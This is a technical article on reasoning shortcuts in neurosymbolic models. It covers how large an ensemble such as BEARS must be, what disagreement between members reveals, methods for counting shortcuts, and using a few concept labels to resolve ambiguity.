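Most of these tasks use small digit images or synthetic pictures, with clear concepts and exact rules. BDD-OIA is the only one with real scenes, and it violates the assumptions behind the theory of shortcuts.

The theory assumes that the input determines the concepts. Song and Hoehndorf also trained a model with full concept labels on BDD-OIA-6c, and it reached a concept F1 of only 0.456 and a concept ECE of 0.126. Shortcuts can't explain these errors, because the model was trained on the correct concepts. The input consists of features that another network extracted from each image, and these may lack some of the information needed to identify the concepts. BEARS was calibrated almost as well as this supervised model, with an ECE of 0.184, but much of its remaining uncertainty may not come from shortcuts.

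The theory also assumes that the concepts determine the label. The stop rule for BDD-OIA-6c matches the recorded action on 97.1% of the images, so even perfect concepts would sometimes give the wrong label. In the 2024 experiments on the full dataset, label F1 was about 0.7, so the members were far from fitting the labels perfectly.

Ensemble members can disagree because of different shortcuts, unclear images or ordinary training errors. Disagreement on BDD-OIA is therefore a reason to check a concept, but it does not show that a shortcut is the cause.

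## How many ensemble members are needed?

If each member commits to one interpretation of the concepts, an ensemble needs at least as many members as there are interpretations to represent. For MNIST-Half, the minimum is three. Independent training runs often learn the same interpretation, so finding all of them usually takes more runs than the minimum, though rewarding members for disagreeing can reduce the number. The original tests of BEARS used five members on three tasks and twenty on the fourth. Advice on ensemble size from other fields helps little because it mostly concerns label accuracy, which reasoning shortcuts do not reduce.

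### An upper and a lower bound

In the BEARS paper, Marconato and colleagues prove that an ensemble needs at most one member per solution to reach the highest average concept entropy that any mixture of solutions can reach. They assume that the input determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label. The proof assigns each solution a member that predicts the labels perfectly. Adjusting the members' weights can then reproduce every mixture, including the one with the highest entropy. Solutions with zero weight in that mixture need no member, so the ensemble can have fewer members than there are solutions.

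A lower bound follows from the size of the confusion set. If K members each give one concept vector a probability of 1, their average covers at most K vectors, and its entropy is at most log K. An even split over a confusion set of m vectors has entropy log m, so it requires

K ≥ m

The entropy of an equally weighted average of K members can exceed log K when the members' own predictions are uncertain, because it includes the entropy of those predictions as well as the disagreement between them. The part that comes from disagreement is at most log K. The average gives every vector at least 1/K of the probability that any one member gives it, so no member's divergence from the average exceeds log K.

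Both bounds equal three for MNIST-Half, which has three solutions and three readings of the pair 2+3. They can differ widely in other tasks. The simplified driving task has 27 solutions, but no confusion set has more than three vectors. Three members are enough if the first leaves the three "stop" vectors unchanged, the second maps each to the next in a fixed cycle, and the third maps each to the vector two steps ahead in that cycle.

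MNIST-Even-Odd has 36 solutions, because each of the six readings of the even digits can be combined with any of the six readings of the odd digits. Every training pair is all even or all odd, so each pair has only six readings. Six members can cover these if each member reads both the even and the odd digits differently from the others. A pair such as 0+1, which never occurs in training, has 36 readings and needs 36 members to give each reading equal weight. The minimum number of members therefore depends on which inputs the ensemble must show uncertainty on.

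The upper bound assumes that the weights can be chosen freely, whereas BEARS weights all members equally. Equal weights can do almost as well. In the earlier task of deciding whether one digit is smaller than another, with all four training pairs equally common, the best weights for the three readings are about 0.36, 0.27 and 0.36, which give an average entropy of 0.873. Equal weights give 0.868.

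With equal weights, a larger ensemble can also have lower entropy. If three members each learn a different one of the three solutions of MNIST-Half, the ensemble's entropy for an image of a 2 is 1.10. A fourth member has to repeat one of the solutions, which lowers the entropy to 1.04. With five members, the most even split is two, two and one, which gives an entropy of 1.05.

### Independent runs as random draws

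The bounds assume that someone can choose which solution each member learns. In a plain ensemble, the random start decides. As a rough model, treat each run as an independent draw from the solutions. If three solutions are equally likely, the probability that n runs find all of them is

1 − 3 · (2/3)ⁿ + 3 · (1/3)ⁿ

The second term subtracts the cases in which a particular solution is missing, and the third corrects for subtracting some cases twice. The table compares this case with one in which training reaches the three solutions with illustrative probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05.

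| Runs | Equal: any disagreement | Equal: all three found | Unequal: any disagreement | Unequal: all three found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0% | 19% | 0% |
| 3 | 89% | 22% | 27% | 1% |
| 5 | 99% | 62% | 41% | 4% |
| 10 | over 99% | 95% | 65% | 15% |

Detecting that a concept is ambiguous takes far fewer runs than listing all its interpretations. Two runs that disagree are enough for a warning. But if training strongly favors one solution, even ten runs have about a one-in-three chance of all agreeing.

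Finding a rare solution can require a large ensemble. If 5% of runs reach it, the chance that at least one run finds it is 23% with five runs and 64% with twenty. A 95% chance requires 59 runs, the smallest number n for which 1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95.

The number of runs needed also grows with the number of solutions. Finding all the solutions takes an average of 14.7 runs if there are six equally likely ones, and about 150 if there are 36. Real tasks probably require more runs, because solutions are seldom equally likely. Bortolotti and colleagues compared true and predicted digits on MNIST-SumParity, where the label is whether the sum of two digits is odd, and found that trained models tend to merge concepts. Many runs may therefore end in the same few simple solutions.

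Training each member on a different resample of the data is unlikely to help much. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) separates the uncertainty due to random seeds from that due to resampling the data on CIFAR-10. Judged by the slope of a fitted line, resampling contributed about 0.11 times as much uncertainty as the seeds on the full dataset, and 0.21 times as much on only 5% of it. For shortcuts, new seeds are also preferable because a resample with the same combinations of concepts as the original data has exactly the same solutions.

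### What a reward for disagreement changes

A diversity reward makes the runs dependent, because each new member is trained to avoid the readings of earlier ones. At best, every member finds a new solution, so three members find all three solutions for MNIST-Half. If each member after the first instead finds a new solution with a probability of 0.8 while any remain, three members find all three with a probability of 64%, and five with a probability of 97%. For independent runs with equally likely solutions, these probabilities are 22% and 62%. The value of 0.8 is again only illustrative.

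The reward depends on how many earlier members share a reading. Suppose all members are certain and j of the t − 1 earlier members hold the same reading of an image. In BEARS, the KL term for member t is log t − log(1 + j) if it copies that reading and log t if it finds a new one. A new reading therefore has an advantage of log(1 + j) over copying, which is largest when the copied reading is the most common one. This larger advantage helps when most starting points lead to the same solution.

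However, the implementation divides the KL term by log t, so the advantage shrinks as the ensemble grows. A new reading's advantage over one that only one earlier member has learned is 1.00 for the second member, 0.43 for the fifth and 0.23 for the twentieth, before multiplication by γ₁. Marconato and colleagues used a γ₁ of 0.1 on BDD-OIA, which reduces the twentieth member's advantage to 0.023. A drop of about 2% in the probability of the correct label would cancel it. Later members may therefore add few new readings unless γ₁ increases with log t.

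### Sizes used in practice

Marconato and colleagues used five ensemble members for MNIST-Half, MNIST-Even-Odd and Kandinsky, and twenty for BDD-OIA because it has more shortcuts. They write that 5 to 10 members were enough to improve shortcut awareness dramatically in their experiments, and that even two can improve calibration if their beliefs are strongly opposed. The paper reports no experiment that varies the number of members, so it does not show whether three would have done as well as five or whether twenty was too few.

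To justify the larger ensemble, the paper compares the number of shortcuts in BDD-OIA with the 49 it reports for MNIST-Even-Odd. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) is the source of the 49, which it gets by counting seven possible readings of the even digits and seven of the odd ones. The correct count is six of each. For the even digits, the derivation starts with ten possible readings of an 8 and rules out 0, 1 and 3. But an 8 can be read as a 3 if the network reads 0, 2, 4 and 6 as 5, 7, 9 and 1, since all four sums are then correct. Instead of 3, the derivation should have ruled out 2, which would require reading a 4 as 10, and 9, which would require reading a 0 as −1.

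An exhaustive search by Takemura and colleagues confirms that there are 36 solutions, the intended one and 35 shortcuts. The figure of 49 still appears, for example in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), a paper on avoiding shortcuts with prototypes.

By the correct count, five members are one too few for an even split on MNIST-Even-Odd. The next table gives the same comparison for all four tasks, assuming that members are certain and equally weighted.

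| Task | Members used | Readings of one training input | Highest entropy with that many members | Entropy of an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half, one pair | 5 | 3 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| MNIST-Even-Odd, one pair | 5 | 6 | 1.61 | 1.79 |
| Kandinsky, one object | 5 | 9 | 1.61 | 2.20 |
| BDD-OIA, nine concepts of a "stop" image | 20 | 280 | 3.00 | 5.63 |

In Kandinsky, the rules depend only on whether objects match in shape or color, so the three shapes and three colors can be renamed in any way without changing the result, and an object can be assigned any of the nine combinations. Labeling some objects reduces the number of possible combinations, and Marconato and colleagues began their Kandinsky experiment with ten labeled red squares.

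For BDD-OIA, the BEARS paper counts 7²¹ · 57¹¹⁴ · 280²⁸⁰ shortcuts, or about 10⁹⁰³. No ensemble could include them all, but the lower bound on ensemble size depends on a much smaller number. According to the 2023 count, 280 combinations of the nine concepts for moving forward and stopping lead to "stop". Twenty members, each certain of one combination, could represent at most 20 of these.

Showing that single yes-or-no concepts are in doubt is much easier. If one member outputs "red light" without "pedestrian" and another outputs the reverse, both concepts have an average probability of one half, the maximum uncertainty. Two opposed members can therefore be useful even on a task with a huge number of solutions, although they would not show which other combinations are possible.

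Extra knowledge can lower the number of members needed. If every digit in MNIST-Even-Odd must have a different value, Takemura and colleagues find only one shortcut. It maps 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 to 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3, and 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 to 6, 8, 0, 2 and 4. Two members can then represent all the remaining ambiguity.

### Why thirty samples do not replace several members

Marconato and colleagues drew 30 samples for both MC dropout and the Laplace approximation, and reported that the number of samples made little difference. This is expected because both methods sample mostly from the neighborhood of one trained network. Taking 3,000 samples instead of 30 estimates the average over that neighborhood more precisely, but the average still reflects a single shortcut.

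Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, measured a similar effect for ordinary image classifiers. They scored each method by its deep ensemble equivalent, the number of independently trained networks that would perform as well. They computed this from the label log-likelihood after adjusting each method's overall confidence. Many popular methods averaged dozens of samples but were equivalent to only a few independent networks. Dropout, the Laplace approximation and variational inference did worst, and methods that sampled around a single minimum of the loss stopped improving as more samples were added.

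Snapshot ensembles, an intermediate case, save several versions of a network during a single training run. The learning rate repeatedly rises and falls so that the network can leave one low point of the loss and reach another. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, their deep ensemble equivalent grew almost in proportion to the number of snapshots, but on ImageNet it soon leveled off. *Noisy Deep Ensemble* (2025) also found that the accuracy of snapshot ensembles plateaued, and attributed this to less diverse predictions. Its own method, which creates members by injecting noise, kept improving much like an ordinary ensemble.

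Snapshots from a single run may save training time, but they are a risky substitute for separate runs when the goal is to find shortcuts. Once a network fits the labels, the training loss does not push it toward another solution, and to reach one it would have to pass through a region where it fits the labels badly.

### Why label accuracy is a poor guide to ensemble size

Most research on ensemble size finds diminishing returns. Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, derived how the expected log loss of n independent networks falls with n. For a single example,

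L(n) ≈ −log μ + σ² / (2μ²n)

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance, over training runs, of the probability that a network gives to the correct label. The first term is the loss of an infinitely large ensemble. The second is the remaining gap, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so five members close 80% of the gap and twenty close 95%. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the loss followed a similar curve but fell slightly more slowly than 1/n. The curve was regular enough for Lobacheva and colleagues to predict the loss of large ensembles from just six trained networks.

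Later results fit this pattern. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* tested every subset of a set of eight networks for tabular data. Four members achieved about 85% of the improvement that all eight did. The 1/n rule predicts nearly the same, since (1 − 1/4) / (1 − 1/8) is 86%. Adding more members mainly made the result depend less on which networks were included. *Modern Neural Networks for Small Tabular Datasets* (2025), a study of soil mapping, tried 1 to 64 members and found little gain in accuracy beyond about 16.

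The same formula shows why such results do not transfer to reasoning shortcuts. Every solution gives the correct training label a probability of 1, so μ is 1, σ² is 0, and the expected label loss is the same for one member as for a hundred. Someone who adds members until label accuracy stops improving could stop after the first. On MNIST-Half, a single DeepProbLog model got 98% of the sums right and a five-member ensemble got 99%, so label accuracy is little help in choosing the ensemble size. Yet the entropy for an ambiguous digit can rise from 0 with one member to 1.10 with three.

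Calibration can also need more members than accuracy does before it stabilizes. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026) tests shallow ensembles, in which 4 to 64 members share most of their network, on predicting the energies of atoms and the forces on them. Results for one material, barium titanate, were occasionally miscalibrated even with 64 members, and adding members could not make up for a bad training run.

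Problems in which the ensemble has to explore offer a closer comparison. In a linear bandit, an algorithm repeatedly chooses an option and sees only that option's reward, which depends on d unknown numbers. Ensemble sampling picks a random member each time and follows its estimate, so the members must differ enough for every promising direction to be tried. *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (2026) proves guarantees for an ensemble whose size grows roughly as d log d. For d = 50, its rule gives 316 members, compared with 922 under an earlier rule, and the smaller ensemble performed about as well. These numbers do not carry over to neurosymbolic models, but they illustrate how much larger an ensemble may have to be when its purpose is coverage.

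### One large network or several small ones?

A fixed parameter budget can go into one large network or several smaller ones. Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov (2020) compared the two options on CIFAR-100 in *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget*. A single large network reached 80.6% accuracy, while sixteen thinner networks with the same total number of parameters reached 82.52%. Lobacheva and colleagues found the same advantage for a range of budgets, provided the budget was large enough.

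The argument for splitting the budget is stronger for shortcuts. Making a network larger does not push it to represent more than one solution if it is trained only on labels, whereas several small networks can each learn a different one. The members need only be large enough to fit the labels. If they are too small, they may be more likely to learn solutions that merge concepts, because those solutions have fewer categories to separate. These are theoretical predictions, and the experiments on splitting a budget covered only ordinary image classification.

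### What each additional member costs

Marconato and colleagues state that the training time of BEARS grows linearly with the number of members. They also timed training on one batch of 64 examples from MNIST-Half, using the last of five members, but they give no unit for these times.

| | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
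| Plain ensemble, fifth member | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| BEARS, fifth member | 0.073 | 0.085 | 0.072 |

The paper describes the computation needed to train BEARS as comparable to that for a plain ensemble, but the fifth BEARS member took 2.3 to 4.3 times as long per batch. If members two to four each take as long as the fifth, a full BEARS ensemble with DeepProbLog takes about 28 times as long to train as a single model, for the same number of batches per member.

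Training compute grows linearly with the number of members only if the earlier members' predictions are stored. Member t is compared with t − 1 earlier members. Recomputing their predictions adds a total of K(K − 1)/2 forward passes per batch over the training of K members, which is 10 for five members but 190 for twenty. Because the earlier members no longer change, one can compute their concept probabilities once for each training image and save them. This doesn't work directly if training randomly crops or distorts the images, since the saved predictions would be for different versions of the images.

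The members of a plain ensemble can train at the same time on different machines. BEARS has to train its members in sequence, so larger ensembles take longer to train. Both need one forward pass per member at prediction time. Some single-model methods, including those that learn a joint distribution over concepts, don't require choosing an ensemble size.

### Deciding when to stop

No published rule gives the right number of members for a new task, but the bounds and the coverage calculations suggest a workable procedure:

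1. Estimate how many readings the rules and data allow for the concepts that matter, by hand or with a tool that counts shortcuts. The largest such number is the minimum for an even split. If it is out of reach, decide whether doubt about single concepts is enough.
2. Train a few members and discard any that do not reach the required label accuracy alone.
3. After each new member, compute the entropy of the averaged concepts, how much of it comes from disagreement, and how many different interpretations the members hold. Two members share an interpretation if their cross-table is almost diagonal.
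4. Continue until several new members in a row add neither disagreement nor a new interpretation.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with new seeds and check that it finds the same interpretations.

If the members are independent, step 3 can average the entropy over every subset of a given size, as in the study of tabular networks, rather than follow the order of training. Eight members give 70 subsets of four, with no further training. The averages show whether the curve has flattened or the last few members merely happened to agree. This method does not work for BEARS, where each member depends on the earlier ones, so the entire sequence has to be repeated.

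The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next run will find a new interpretation. It divides the number of interpretations that have appeared only once by the number of independent runs so far. If five runs learn interpretations A, A, A, B and C, the estimate is 2/5, so it is too early to stop.

An ensemble may still be missing solutions when the curve is flat. If ten independent runs find no new solution, unseen solutions could together still account for up to 26% of runs, at 95% confidence. This upper limit falls to 14% after 20 such runs and to 5% after 59.

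The procedure is most likely to fail when one solution dominates. In the unequal case above, five independent runs have a 59% chance of all learning the same solution. The entropy then stays at zero, as it would for a task without shortcuts. The count from step 1 is the main protection against this error. If the rules allow three readings and all members agree on one, the ensemble has missed the other two, and the next step is to increase the diversity reward or change the architecture.

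Entropy can also mislead in less obvious ways. On MNIST-Half, adding a fourth member lowers it even though nothing is wrong, so a single drop is not a reason to stop adding members. For a yes-or-no concept, two members that give opposite answers already bring the entropy to its maximum of log 2, and the curve stays flat even if later members learn new combinations of concept values. An average over all images can hide an ambiguity in a rare concept, such as a traffic sign that appears in one image out of a hundred. Computing the entropy both for each concept separately and for whole concept vectors avoids the last two problems.

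Training more members with new random seeds will not necessarily find every solution. All the runs share an architecture, a training method and a dataset, and if these make a solution very hard to reach, every run will probably miss it. When an unnoticed shortcut would do serious harm, it is better to train some members with a different architecture than to add more with the same one.

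## Can disagreement identify a shortcut and help correct it?

If two ensemble members get every training label right but assign different concepts to the same image, at least one of them has learned a reasoning shortcut. Their disagreement shows where the labels don't determine the concepts, but neither it nor a majority vote shows which assignment is correct. That requires outside information, such as a concept label or an extra rule, and the ensemble can help choose which images to label. Members that all agree may still share a shortcut, so the rules and the data are worth analyzing as well as the trained models.

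### What disagreement proves

The inference from disagreement to a shortcut depends on four conditions:

- The input determines its concepts, and the concepts determine the label.
- The rules and the names of the concepts are fixed.
- Both members give every correct training label a probability close to 1.
- The image shows a combination of concepts that occurs in the training data.

Under these conditions, every reading leads to the correct label, but only one matches the true concepts. If the members give m different readings of an image, at least m − 1 of those readings are wrong. So if three members learn the three solutions of MNIST-Half, at least two of them have learned shortcuts, and we can tell this without concept labels. Disagreement is weaker evidence on combinations that never occur in training, because it may come from poor generalization rather than a shortcut.

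Agreement between models on the concepts does not show that a task has no shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues explain in their survey that models that fit the labels optimally must agree on the concepts if the task has no shortcuts, but can also agree if it has some.

Agreement between runs is stronger evidence that a digit is unambiguous when training spreads more evenly over the possible solutions. Suppose the labels are initially considered equally likely to determine a digit or to leave three readings open, and then five independent runs agree. If training reaches three open readings equally often, all five runs would agree in 1 of 81 cases, so the probability that the digit is ambiguous falls from 50% to about 1%. If training reaches them with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, all five would agree in 59% of cases, so the probability falls only to 37%. These frequencies are usually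 unknown, so agreement alone gives no reliable estimate of whether the digit is ambiguous.

### Why a majority vote does not settle the question

Voting works well when members make independent mistakes and each is right more often than not. But training may favor a shortcut over the intended solution. Suppose 60% of runs learn a particular shortcut and 40% learn the intended solution. The majority vote then favors the shortcut about 75% of the time with 11 runs and about 98% of the time with 101. Adding members makes the vote a better measure of which solution training favors, but it doesn't add evidence about what the images show.

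Vote counts are even less informative in a BEARS ensemble, because BEARS trains its members to differ from one another. If five members split two, two and one over the three solutions of MNIST-Half, any of the three could be the intended one.

### False alarms and missed shortcuts

Members can disagree without a shortcut, and they can share one without disagreeing.

| Problem | Effect | Check |
|---|---|---|
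| Undertrained member | Its concepts may fit no solution | Measure each member's label accuracy, and compare concepts only where both labels are right |
| Noisy images or labels | Members guess differently | See whether the disagreement covers most images of a concept or only scattered ones |
| Diversity reward too strong | Members give up correct labels to differ | Continue training without the reward and see whether the disagreement remains |
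| Bias shared by all members | All learn the same shortcut | Analyze the task, or change the architecture or the loss |

Undertraining can explain only some of the disagreement between accurate ensemble members. If two members each predict the correct sum for 98% of the digit pairs, at least one of them is wrong on at most 4% of the pairs. Any two solutions of MNIST-Half differ on every 2+3 and 2+4, which make up half of the pairs if the four sums are equally common. Two members that learned different solutions would therefore read the digits differently on at least 46% of all pairs while both getting the sum right.

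Unclear images can make ensemble members disagree about concepts even when both predict the right label. For two smudged digits with a sum of 5, one member may guess (2, 3) and another (3, 2). A shortcut usually changes how a member reads nearly every image of a concept, so it produces a large count in one cell of a cross-table of the members' concept predictions. For real scenes, a model trained on a sample with concept labels is a useful reference, since its remaining errors suggest how unclear the images are.

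Continued training on labels alone can expose disagreement that comes only from the diversity reward. A member that has learned a solution already fits the labels as well as possible, so its concepts should hardly change, but a member that the reward has pushed away from every solution should move back toward one.

A shared bias is harder to notice because it produces no disagreement. *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, gives an example from ordinary image classifiers. Hidayat placed MNIST digits on photographs and gave each digit its own set of backgrounds, so that the background alone predicted the digit during training. One test paired the same backgrounds with different digits.

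| Backgrounds per digit | Test accuracy, 1 network | Test accuracy, 8 networks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| 8 | 71.3% | 88.4% |

With the fewest backgrounds, nearly all predictions followed the background, and averaging more networks did not help. The ensemble helped most when the background was harder to learn and separate runs relied on it to different degrees.

The thesis also supports changing the architecture or the loss. With eight backgrounds per digit, a larger network got 13.0% of the test digits right, compared with 71.3% for the small one. Training the small network with cross-entropy instead of squared error lowered its accuracy by 33.1 percentage points. More runs of one setup can therefore miss a solution that another setup finds easily. These classifiers have no rules or named concepts, so the results carry over to reasoning shortcuts only by analogy.

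### Counting the solutions without training a model

A shared bias cannot affect a check that involves no trained models. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, introduced countrss, a program that counts the solutions of a task from its rules and the combinations of concepts in its training data. It works in three steps:

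1. Represent each concept map as a table of zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever a true concept value maps to a predicted one.
2. Write a logical formula that is true exactly when the table gives the correct label for every combination in the training data.
3. Count the tables that make the formula true.

Exact counting takes too long for complex tasks, so countrss can use an approximate counter. The counter adds random constraints that each remove about half of the solutions, counts the few that remain and scales that count up to estimate the total. The estimate is close to the true number with high probability.

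Bortolotti and colleagues applied countrss to two tasks with three bits: AND, where the label is 1 if all three bits are 1, and XOR, where the label is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. With every combination in the training data, countrss found 6 maps for AND and 24 for XOR. A short calculation gives the same numbers. Reordering the bits never changes either label, which allows 3! = 6 maps. The XOR label also stays the same if the network flips any two bits, so there are four choices of flips (none, or one of three pairs) and 6 × 4 = 24 maps. They call all of these maps shortcuts, but both numbers include the intended map, so AND has 5 shortcuts and XOR has 23.

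The count grows quickly when data are missing. With a single training example, XOR has 192 maps. AND has 48 if the example's label is 1 and 336 if it is 0.

These counts assume that the network predicts each bit from a different true bit and ignores the others. Without this restriction, AND has 7⁷ = 823,543 solutions even with complete data, because each of the seven combinations with the label 0 can map to any of the seven. A count from countrss can therefore be much too low for a network that reads a whole scene at once. Marconato and colleagues note in their survey that a formula without such a restriction would be far too large for current solvers.

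### Testing whether any shortcut exists

The procedure of Takemura and colleagues addresses the simpler question of whether any map other than the intended one fits the rules and data. The user supplies the constraints and the intended meaning of each output. A solver checks that the intended map satisfies the constraints, then excludes it and searches for another. If the search finds none, the task provably has no shortcuts of the kind the procedure covers. Otherwise, the user gets the alternative maps and can see exactly which concepts each one confuses.

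On eight benchmark tasks, some of them reduced versions, the search took at most about half a second, although it stopped after 10,000 maps. But the problem is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently.

By default, the procedure can miss shortcuts because it considers only one-to-one maps, in which every output has a different value. On MNIST-Half, it misses both shortcuts because they merge digits. Ordinary training does not prevent merging, so the unrestricted search is the right one unless the model or its training enforces different values.

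Both countrss and this procedure require a list of the concept combinations in the training data, which may be unknown if no one has labeled the concepts. A partial list can still help, because adding combinations can only remove solutions. If the known combinations rule out every shortcut, the full dataset does too. If shortcuts remain, the unlisted combinations might still exclude them.

These checks help interpret an ensemble. If a task provably has no shortcuts but accurate members disagree, the cause must be imperfect training, noise or a violated assumption. If the solver finds a shortcut where all members agree, the ensemble has missed an alternative reading. Neither check can predict which solution training will reach, so the trained members still provide information that the task alone does not.

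### What concept collapse adds

Concept collapse is the share of possible concept values that a trained model never outputs, so it describes the model rather than the task. Measuring it normally requires concept labels.

High collapse is evidence that a member merges concepts, but low collapse does not show that its concepts are right. A model that swaps every 0 with every 1 still uses both values, so its collapse is zero. Bortolotti and colleagues found poor concepts with both high and zero collapse:

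| Task and model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Even-Odd, DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Kandinsky, Logic Tensor Networks | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.00 |

The measure also counts a value as used if the model predicts it for even one image. A few stray errors in a large test set can hide a collapse, so ignoring values the model rarely predicts is safer.

When ensemble members disagree, collapse (mapping distinct concept values to the same one) can show that a particular member is wrong. But a member that uses every value could still have swapped some of them.

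### How few labels could be enough?

Once a disagreement has revealed an ambiguity, concept labels can resolve it. Takemura and colleagues give a lower limit on the number of labels. If there are k shortcuts and each concept has r possible values, then identifying the intended solution can require no fewer than

⌈log_r(k + 1)⌉

labels in general, because each answer can distinguish at most r cases. MNIST-Even-Odd has 35 shortcuts and ten digit values, so the limit is two. Two labels are also enough, since the true value of one even digit fixes the reading of all the even digits, and one odd digit does the same for the odd ones.

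One suggested way to choose the labels is to ask about the concept on which the remaining solutions disagree most, then discard every solution that contradicts the answer. If the list of solutions can't be computed, an ensemble's members can be used instead, but they may not include the intended solution. For example, if an ensemble contains only the two shortcuts of MNIST-Half, the true label of a 2 contradicts every member, and a new member has to be trained with that label.

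### The Kandinsky annotation experiment

The BEARS paper, by Marconato and colleagues, tests whether an ensemble's uncertainty can guide labeling. In its Kandinsky task, each example has three images with three objects each, and every object has one of three shapes and one of three colors. The model has to decide whether the third image follows a pattern that the first two share, such as "all objects have the same color".

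They started with the shape and color labels of ten red squares, because DeepProbLog did not reach a decent label accuracy without any concept labels. With these ten it did, but through a shortcut. In each round they then computed the entropy of the predicted shape and color for the training objects, and revealed the true shape and color of the ten objects with the highest entropy. They compared three ways of choosing objects:

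- the entropy of a BEARS ensemble
- the entropy of a single DeepProbLog model
- random choice

With BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 queries from a training set of about 36,000 objects. The other two strategies leveled off at about 75%.

A single model's entropy is a poor guide to shortcuts because the model is confident in both correct and incorrect concept predictions. In one Kandinsky shortcut that the paper describes, the model predicts shape from color, so it classifies every red object as a square. It classifies a red circle as a square with the same certainty as an actual red square. The small remaining differences in entropy may reflect how an object was drawn, and they are weak evidence of which concepts the labels leave undetermined. This fits the result that single-model entropy did no better than random choice.

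A simplified calculation shows why disagreement is more informative. Under the Kandinsky rules, a model can rename the shapes, rename the colors and exchange shape with color, which gives 3! × 3! × 2 = 72 one-to-one renamings. The labeled red squares rule out all but eight, which can still swap the other two shapes, swap the other two colors, and exchange shape with color. All eight give a red square the same reading, but they split evenly among four readings for each of the other eight kinds of object, an entropy of log 4, or 1.39. If an ensemble covered these renamings evenly, queries chosen by disagreement would all go to those other kinds, because red squares need no more labels.

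Two well-chosen labels would be enough to identify the intended renaming among the eight. Labeling a blue circle leaves two, and labeling a red circle then rules out the wrong one. The experiment needed far more labels, probably because shortcuts can also merge concepts and because a real network has to learn from images what each shape and color looks like. Choosing ten objects at once can also waste labels if they are all the same kind.

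Some of the gain in this experiment may come from the ensemble or its training rather than from better choices of objects. BEARS both chose the objects and learned from their labels, and the comparison did not include a BEARS ensemble that learned from randomly chosen objects. If the nine kinds of object are equally common, 50 random choices include all of them more than 97% of the time, so missing kinds are unlikely to explain why random choice stalled at 75%. The weight on the concept labels was also 10 for BEARS but 25 for DeepProbLog. In the August 2026 version of their survey, Marconato and colleagues still cite only this experiment as evidence that awareness of shortcuts reduces the labeling needed.

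### The same idea for ordinary classifiers

Training several different predictors and then choosing one with a few labels also works outside neurosymbolic models. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give the example of training images of cows on grass and camels on sand. One classifier can use the animal and another the background, and both fit the training data perfectly. Labelling a single image of a cow in a desert shows which classifier is right.

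Their method, DivDis, needs labeled training data and unlabeled images from the setting where people will use the classifier. It has two stages:

1. Train one network with several output heads. Every head has to fit the training labels, while a penalty makes the heads' predictions on the unlabeled images close to statistically independent.
2. Label the few images on which the heads differ most, and keep the head that gets the most of them right.

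The penalty in the first stage is the mutual information between two heads' predictions ŷ_i and ŷ_j:

KL( p(ŷ_i, ŷ_j) ‖ p(ŷ_i) · p(ŷ_j) )

The mutual information between two heads' predictions is zero when one prediction gives no information about the other. Lee and colleagues use this measure instead of simply rewarding different answers, because a head that always gives the opposite answer would still use the same feature of the image. In tests where an irrelevant feature predicted the training labels perfectly, their method, DivDis, with 4 new labels beat two methods that fine-tuned a network on 128.

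D-BAT, which Pagliardini and colleagues proposed in 2022, also rewards disagreement on unlabeled images from outside the training distribution. It trains its predictors one after another, as BEARS does.

### What changes when the rules are given

Because the rules are given, the names of the concepts matter, so DivDis's mutual-information penalty would be a poor choice for finding some shortcuts. Suppose half of the images show only a red light and the other half only a pedestrian. A correct model and one that swaps the two concepts disagree on every image, but each model's output determines the other's, so their mutual information is log 2, the highest possible value here. The penalty would therefore be as large for the swap as for an exact copy of the correct model, whereas the KL term in BEARS gives the swap the full reward for disagreement.

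An ordinary label can separate the two classifiers for cows and camels, because they predict different labels for new images. But we need a concept label or a different rule, such as the one for an ambulance, to separate a correct driving model from one that swaps red lights and pedestrians.

Choosing the best member works only if the ensemble contains a good one. Lee and colleagues used two heads by default, which is enough when there are two plausible features. A neurosymbolic task can have thousands of solutions, and then it is safer to train further on the new labels, as in the Kandinsky experiment.

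### Labeling one example of each concept from the start

Recent work on correcting shortcuts often does not use an ensemble. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) starts with one labeled image per concept value, such as one image of each digit. Its method, Soft-PNet, uses each image and altered copies of it to compute a prototype, the concept's average position in the network's internal representation. For each training input, it collects concept combinations that give the correct label and scores them by how close the input's parts are to the matching prototypes. Training then moves the network's predictions toward the highest-scoring combinations.

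They compared Soft-PNet with an earlier method that searches the same combinations without prototypes.

| Task | Digit accuracy without prototypes | Digit accuracy with Soft-PNet |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Even-Odd | 27% | 96% |
| Visual Sudoku (4 × 4 boards of digit images) | 32% | 99% |

When concept values are few and easy to tell apart, labeling one example of each is probably a better first step than training an ensemble. On MNIST-Even-Odd this takes ten labels, more than the theoretical minimum of two, but it doesn't require finding the solutions first.

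Prototypes are less reliable when the images of a concept do not form a clear group in the network's representation. According to the survey by Marconato and colleagues, neither prototypes nor ordinary concept labels have prevented all shortcuts on BDD-OIA. In such tasks, an ensemble can still help decide which of many concepts most need labels, but the evidence that choosing this way reduces the number of labels needed comes from the much simpler Kandinsky images.

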